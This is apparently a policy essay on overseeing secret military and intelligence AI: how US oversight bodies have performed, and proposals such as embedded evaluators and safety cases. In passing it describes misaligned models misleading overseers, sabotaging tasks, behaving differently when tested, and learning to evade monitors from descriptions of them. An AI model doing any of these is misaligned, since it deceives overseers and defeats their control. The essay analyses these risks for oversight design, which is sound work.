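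Citizens cannot watch secret programmes themselves, so they depend on Congress, the courts, government lawyers, inspectors general and whistleblowers. These overseers ask whether officials acted lawfully and effectively and can justify their decisions. AI makes decisions harder to justify. Suppose an analyst recommends an air strike because a model ranked a building as a likely weapons store. An inspector with the right clearance can read the file and question the analyst, but cannot properly judge the recommendation if the analyst does not know why the model ranked the building so highly.

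In Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, Deeks argues for relying heavily on the traditional overseers while also finding alternatives, and she does not expect any single remedy to be enough. AI companies could be one alternative, but when Anthropic tried to limit how the Pentagon used Claude, the Pentagon changed suppliers. Overseers also have little time to learn, because security agencies are racing to adopt AI, mostly in classified settings, as Patel (2025) notes in *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI*.

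Deeks is mainly concerned with holding officials to account. A misaligned model would make this even harder, because it could mislead the officials as well as the people checking them.

### How existing overseers have performed

Oversight of secret work can fail because nobody tells the reviewer about a problem, the reviewer lacks the skill to understand it, or the reviewer cannot stop the work. The long records of four American institutions show all of these failures.

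#### The congressional intelligence committees

The Senate created its intelligence committee in 1976 and the House followed in 1977, after investigations exposed illegal spying on Americans and plots to assassinate foreign leaders. Agencies must keep both committees "fully and currently informed". The committees can issue subpoenas and help set the agencies' budgets. For the most sensitive covert operations, the president may limit notice to eight congressional leaders.

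The Senate committee's best-known success is its study of the CIA's secret detention and interrogation programme. Committee staff went through more than six million pages of CIA records and concluded that the agency had misled the White House, Congress and the public about how well its harsh methods worked. The committee published a summary in 2014, almost six years after the programme ended. CIA employees improperly searched the computers that the agency had provided for the staff's work, and the agency's director later apologized.

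The committees did much worse with the warrantless surveillance that President George W. Bush authorized after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The White House briefed only a few members and did not let them consult their staff. In July 2003, Senator Jay Rockefeller, the Senate committee's vice chairman, told Vice President Dick Cheney in a handwritten letter that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and could not fully evaluate the programme. Rockefeller kept a sealed copy of the letter, and the surveillance continued. A senator briefed in the same way about a misaligned model would also be unable to fully evaluate it.

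In 2026, the House committee approved an intelligence bill that would greatly increase spending on frontier models for intelligence collection and cyber operations. According to ExecutiveGov's *House FY2027 Intelligence Authorization Act Focuses on AI, Oversight and OSINT*, the bill would also bar agencies from hiding financial information from the committees. This provision suggests that legislators doubt they always get complete information.

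#### Inspectors general

Inspectors general work inside agencies but report to both the agency's head and Congress. They can demand records and question staff. The defence secretary can block an investigation by the Pentagon's inspector general on national security grounds, but must then inform Congress.

In December 2019, the Justice Department's inspector general found at least 17 significant errors or omissions in the FBI's applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's campaign. The court that approved the wiretaps had not noticed them. The inspector general found them because his staff could compare the applications with the FBI's files.

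An earlier inquiry was less effective. Three former NSA employees and a former congressional staff member complained in 2002 that the agency was wasting money on Trailblazer, a system for analysing digital communications, when a cheaper alternative existed. The Pentagon's inspector general largely agreed in a secret 2004 report, but the NSA did not abandon Trailblazer until 2006, and the public could not read even a heavily redacted version until 2011.

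Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025, including the Pentagon's. A federal judge ruled the dismissals illegal that September but did not reinstate the inspectors general. The 2026 intelligence bill would give the intelligence agencies' inspector general more investigative powers, but these would be less effective if the president could dismiss the inspector general for using them.

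#### The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court

Congress created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court in 1978 to approve surveillance for intelligence purposes. Its 11 judges usually hear only from the government. Since 2015, they have been able to appoint outside advisers, including technical experts.

In 2011, Judge John Bates ruled that part of the NSA's internet surveillance was unconstitutional because it collected tens of thousands of purely domestic communications a year. The agency changed its procedures. Bates could act because the government had told the court that its earlier descriptions of the collection were inaccurate.

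The court had also failed for more than two years to notice that the NSA was breaking its rules on searching telephone records. From 2006, it let the NSA collect Americans' telephone records in bulk, on the condition that analysts search them only for numbers with a reasonable link to terrorism. In January 2009, the government admitted that an automated system had been checking the records against about 17,800 numbers, of which only about 1,900 met the standard. The NSA also told the court that nobody at the agency had a complete technical understanding of the system, even though it was ordinary software, which is much easier to inspect than a frontier model.

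The court can still refuse or limit surveillance, but it does not approve the AI models that agencies use. It would consider a misaligned model only if the model affected surveillance that the court was supervising.

#### The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board

This independent board has five seats. It reviews counterterrorism programmes for their effects on privacy and civil liberties, and its members can see classified records. It can advise agencies and publish reports but cannot stop a programme.

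In January 2014, the board reported finding no case in which the bulk collection of telephone records made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. A majority also concluded that the programme had no adequate legal basis. Congress ended it the following year. But the board began this work only after Edward Snowden leaked the programme's existence. It had no members from early 2008 to August 2012, while the collection was under way.

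Trump removed the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board in January 2025, leaving it with one member, two short of a quorum. A judge ruled the removals unlawful, but an appeals court suspended the ruling. Even a full board could examine a military model only if counterterrorism was involved.

### Proposals for secret AI programmes

#### Cleared outside auditors

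A law could require an agency to let cleared experts from outside the government examine a frontier model before the agency uses it. The experts would work in a secure building, with access to the weights and training records and permission to retrain a copy of the model. They would give a classified report to the agency and Congress and publish a summary, much as the Drell panel did for nuclear weapons.

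The Federation of American Scientists compares its plan for outside assessors to FedRAMP, the federal scheme for approving cloud services. Under FedRAMP, outsiders test a product but government officials decide whether to authorize it. A similar arrangement for AI would give agencies independent technical advice, which they could ignore.

An agency could also avoid scrutiny by deciding that the auditors did not need to know about a programme. Congress would therefore have to give them a legal right of access, like the one the Pentagon's testing office has. Finding auditors might be harder. Full clearances are generally limited to US citizens, which rules out many alignment researchers, and vetting can take longer than a model stays at the frontier. The government would need to clear a group of experts before a problem arose.

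Auditors could stop a model only if the agency needed their approval to deploy it or pay for it. Without that power, they would be like the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which can inspect secret plants but cannot close them.

#### Evaluators inside the developer

On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower AI development and promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. In Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), the evaluation company argues that testing only the finished model misses three kinds of danger:

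- A model could do damage inside the company before release, for example by interfering with its successor's training.
- A company's monitoring may not cover every use of a model.
- A model may recognize a test and change its behaviour.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that METR had begun this work. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may challenge in public.

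Other evaluators get less access. Anthropic plans three levels, and evaluators at the lowest need its permission to publish. SecureBio, which is reviewing part of Anthropic's risk report on chemical and biological weapons, started at that level. Anthropic also pays the consulting company Accenture for evaluation work, although the two already had a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators published an open letter opposing this kind of commercial tie.

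OpenAI announced four assessors on November 16, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

| Assessor | Main task | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Check whether models could secretly work against their developers | Six people for four months |
| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities within agreed limits |
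| Transluce | Check OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire | Study models' internal activity and help fix problems | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI can often approve the assessors' staff and choose which of its own employees they may speak to. The magazine's parent organization has sued OpenAI, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also calls the pilot much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had offered. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz agrees, but welcomes the programme as a voluntary step with credible partners.

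Under its terms with OpenAI, Apollo Research cannot publish what an employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently (Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, so readers would know that something was missing but not what it was.

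These evaluators could be very useful for military models that start out as civilian ones, because they could find a hidden aim during training, before the Pentagon received the model. But they could not examine the model on a classified network, where Anthropic itself cannot observe Claude Gov, or check changes that an agency made later. Neither company is known to have given them access to classified deployments.

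Skilled evaluators can also have more material than they can handle. In August, Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, wrote that the AI agents helping to analyse the records were often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. Even if the evaluators found a serious fault, they could not stop a training run. No law requires the programme, so the companies could end it.

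Evaluators who use the company's hardware also depend on its good behaviour, as the Senate staff did when they used CIA computers.

#### Secret capabilities and public alignment methods

*Private Capabilities, Public Alignment*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong, proposes that states keep secret how they make models more powerful but publish how they keep them under control. They would release the code, training procedures and tests they use for alignment, along with the results of attempts to break their models. Outsiders would have to reproduce the work before a state deployed the model. An independent body would decide what counts as alignment, and states would have to disclose alignment failures.

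The argument for publishing better alignment methods is that they help rivals avoid losing control of their models without helping them build stronger ones. If an American agency found a better way to detect deception, publishing it would let both countries use it, while keeping it secret would leave China's models more dangerous to everyone.

One objection is that sharing alignment results can also reveal how to make models more capable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, trains models to give answers that people prefer, which makes them both better behaved and more useful. The essay accepts this but argues that some work, such as monitoring tools and tests, adds little capability, and that developers could remove the sensitive details from methods that improve both alignment and capability. Where that is impossible, it argues that a small loss of advantage is better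 than having every country work on alignment in secret.

Its stronger claim that publishing alignment methods "costs nothing strategically" is wrong. An army benefits from a model that reliably follows its instructions, so a good alignment method can have military value. An attacker could also use a detailed description of a monitoring system to avoid detection, and a model trained on that description could learn to do the same.

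Anthropic has raised the leak objection in a real case. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR published its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, admitted that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that full publication would give competitors a "roadmap" for going faster and so increase the risks, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

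That review was separate from the embedded evaluator programme. Its subject was unusually sensitive, because a developer that explains why its research has accelerated also tells others how to accelerate theirs. Many alignment findings are easier to share. For example, Betley and colleagues could tell other developers that training on insecure code had made a model misaligned without explaining how to build a stronger one.

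METR could at least tell readers that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its own findings depended on the missing evidence. A secret state programme could let its reviewers disclose the same things. If a method was too sensitive to publish, a second cleared team could try to reproduce it.

Public methods would bring in many more skilled reviewers, but those reviewers would still not know how a particular secret model behaved and could not stop an agency from using it.

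#### Protected channels for whistleblowers

Employees and contractors of intelligence agencies can already take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it seems credible. The agency's head then has seven days to forward a credible complaint to the intelligence committees. Other rules protect employees from reprisals for using approved channels.

The channel failed at first in 2019, when the acting Director of National Intelligence withheld a complaint about President Trump's call with Ukraine's president, although the inspector general had found it urgent and credible. Congress received the complaint only after the inspector general told the committees it existed. Trump dismissed the inspector general the following year.

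Using an official channel does not guarantee protection. Thomas Drake, an NSA official, helped the inspector general's inquiry into Trailblazer and later spoke to a reporter. Prosecutors charged him under the Espionage Act in 2010, then dropped the serious charges in exchange for a guilty plea to a minor computer offence.

A channel for reporting problems with secret AI would need to cover the company's employees as well as the agency's, because a researcher at the developer may be the first to recognize a fault. California's SB 53 protects some of these employees when they report a catastrophic risk, but it cannot authorize them to reveal classified information. A federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025 would protect AI workers more broadly. For secret models, Congress could name a cleared recipient with technical staff and let workers report to it without asking a manager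 or agency head.

Whistleblowing might solve the problem of overseers not being told, if an insider noticed the fault and was willing to risk reporting it. The whistleblower would usually have the skill to assess the fault, but the person receiving the complaint might not, and neither could stop the programme alone.

#### Mandatory incident reports to Congress

The law already requires intelligence agencies to tell the congressional intelligence committees about any "significant intelligence failure". The Pentagon must also notify the armed services committees of sensitive military cyber operations within 48 hours. Congress could set a similar deadline for reporting serious AI incidents, such as a model sabotaging its task or breaking into another system. Agencies could meet the deadline with a short first report and give a full explanation later.

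Congress could then withhold money from a dangerous programme, which most other reviewers cannot do. But agencies can report only what they notice, and committees would need technical staff to judge the reports. Congress has had less expertise of its own since it closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995.

#### Safety cases with timed declassification

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Nuclear power stations and offshore oil platforms use them. Apollo Research's work at OpenAI suggests how one for alignment might look, because it tests four claims:

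1. Training did not reward the model for undermining its developers.
2. Strong tests do not make it do so.
3. It has not tried to do so during use inside the company.
4. Monitors would detect the reasoning behind such an attempt.

An agency would set out its evidence for each claim in a classified document, and cleared reviewers would look for gaps. The agency would then release the document at a fixed time. Under the present classification order, officials who cannot name an earlier date or event normally set declassification for ten years later, which would be far too late for a model used for only a year. But because the order lets officials choose an event, they could set declassification for when the model is retired, and the agency could release a shorter, redacted version before then.

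The prospect of publication might make officials more careful about their claims, but they could leave out evidence they wanted to hide and postpone publication if they still considered the information dangerous. A safety case could prevent a model from being used only if the law required approval first.

| Proposal | Would the reviewer be told? | Would the reviewer have the skill? | Could the reviewer stop the work? |
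|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared auditors | Yes, with a legal right of access | Yes, if enough experts have clearances | Only if deployment needs their approval |
| Embedded evaluators | About training, but not later changes by an agency | Mostly | No |
| Public alignment methods | About methods, but not each secret model | Yes | No |
| Whistleblower channels | If an insider notices and speaks up | Only with technical staff | No |
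| Reports to Congress | Only about incidents that someone notices | Only with technical staff | Yes, by withholding money |
| Timed safety cases | Only what the agency includes | Depends on the reviewers | Only if use needs approval |

Combining the proposals would fill some of the gaps. For example, cleared auditors could explain a fault to a committee that controlled the budget, and a whistleblower could tell the auditors what an agency had left out of its safety case.

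### What Congress is considering

The House narrowly passed its defence authorization bill for fiscal 2027 on July 22. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* says the bill would create a Pentagon programme to identify, track, analyse and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities, from development to use. This could help military units learn from each other's failures. But the programme, as described, belongs to the Pentagon, so legislators would still need a guarantee that they would receive its reports.

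The bill would also speed up the approval and deployment of AI models on Pentagon platforms, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*. If approval became faster without more testers, reviewers would have less time to find faults.

The Senate committee approved a separate version in June. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, says that the Senate bill includes measures to improve testing and would restrict some officials' travel until they met reporting requirements. This mild penalty shows how Congress can press the Pentagon for information without cancelling a programme. Field also lists a provision to stop companies from using government data to train commercial models. This would protect secrets, but it might make it harder to use military records to correct a fault in a civilian model.

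In mid-November, committee staff were still negotiating a compromise. If Congress does not pass one by January 3, 2027, both bills will expire and the new Congress will have to start again, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026).

Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and will take control that day. Adam Smith, who is in line to chair the House Armed Services Committee, has said overseeing the Pentagon will be his party's top priority there. He wants more public testimony from senior officials, a new investigations subcommittee and a close look at contracts with private companies. His plans could cover what AI vendors promise the Pentagon and what tests the department carries out, though they are not specifically about alignment.

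Other plans deal with AI more directly. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to expand incident reporting and to require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. The bill's Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes.

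More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. It plans to use its members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies to find out what caused serious AI incidents and to advise Congress. As an informal group, it can share expertise quickly but has no subpoena power.

Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker, has not ruled out a special House committee on AI, but some incoming committee leaders oppose the idea because it would take work away from them. The armed services committees oversee the Pentagon and the intelligence committees oversee the spy agencies, so both sets of committees could miss a fault in a secret model that the Pentagon and the spy agencies both use.

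The new majority can hold hearings and issue subpoenas without Republican votes, but passing a law will be harder. Lau and colleagues give the Democrats at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a Trump veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, assuming every member voted.
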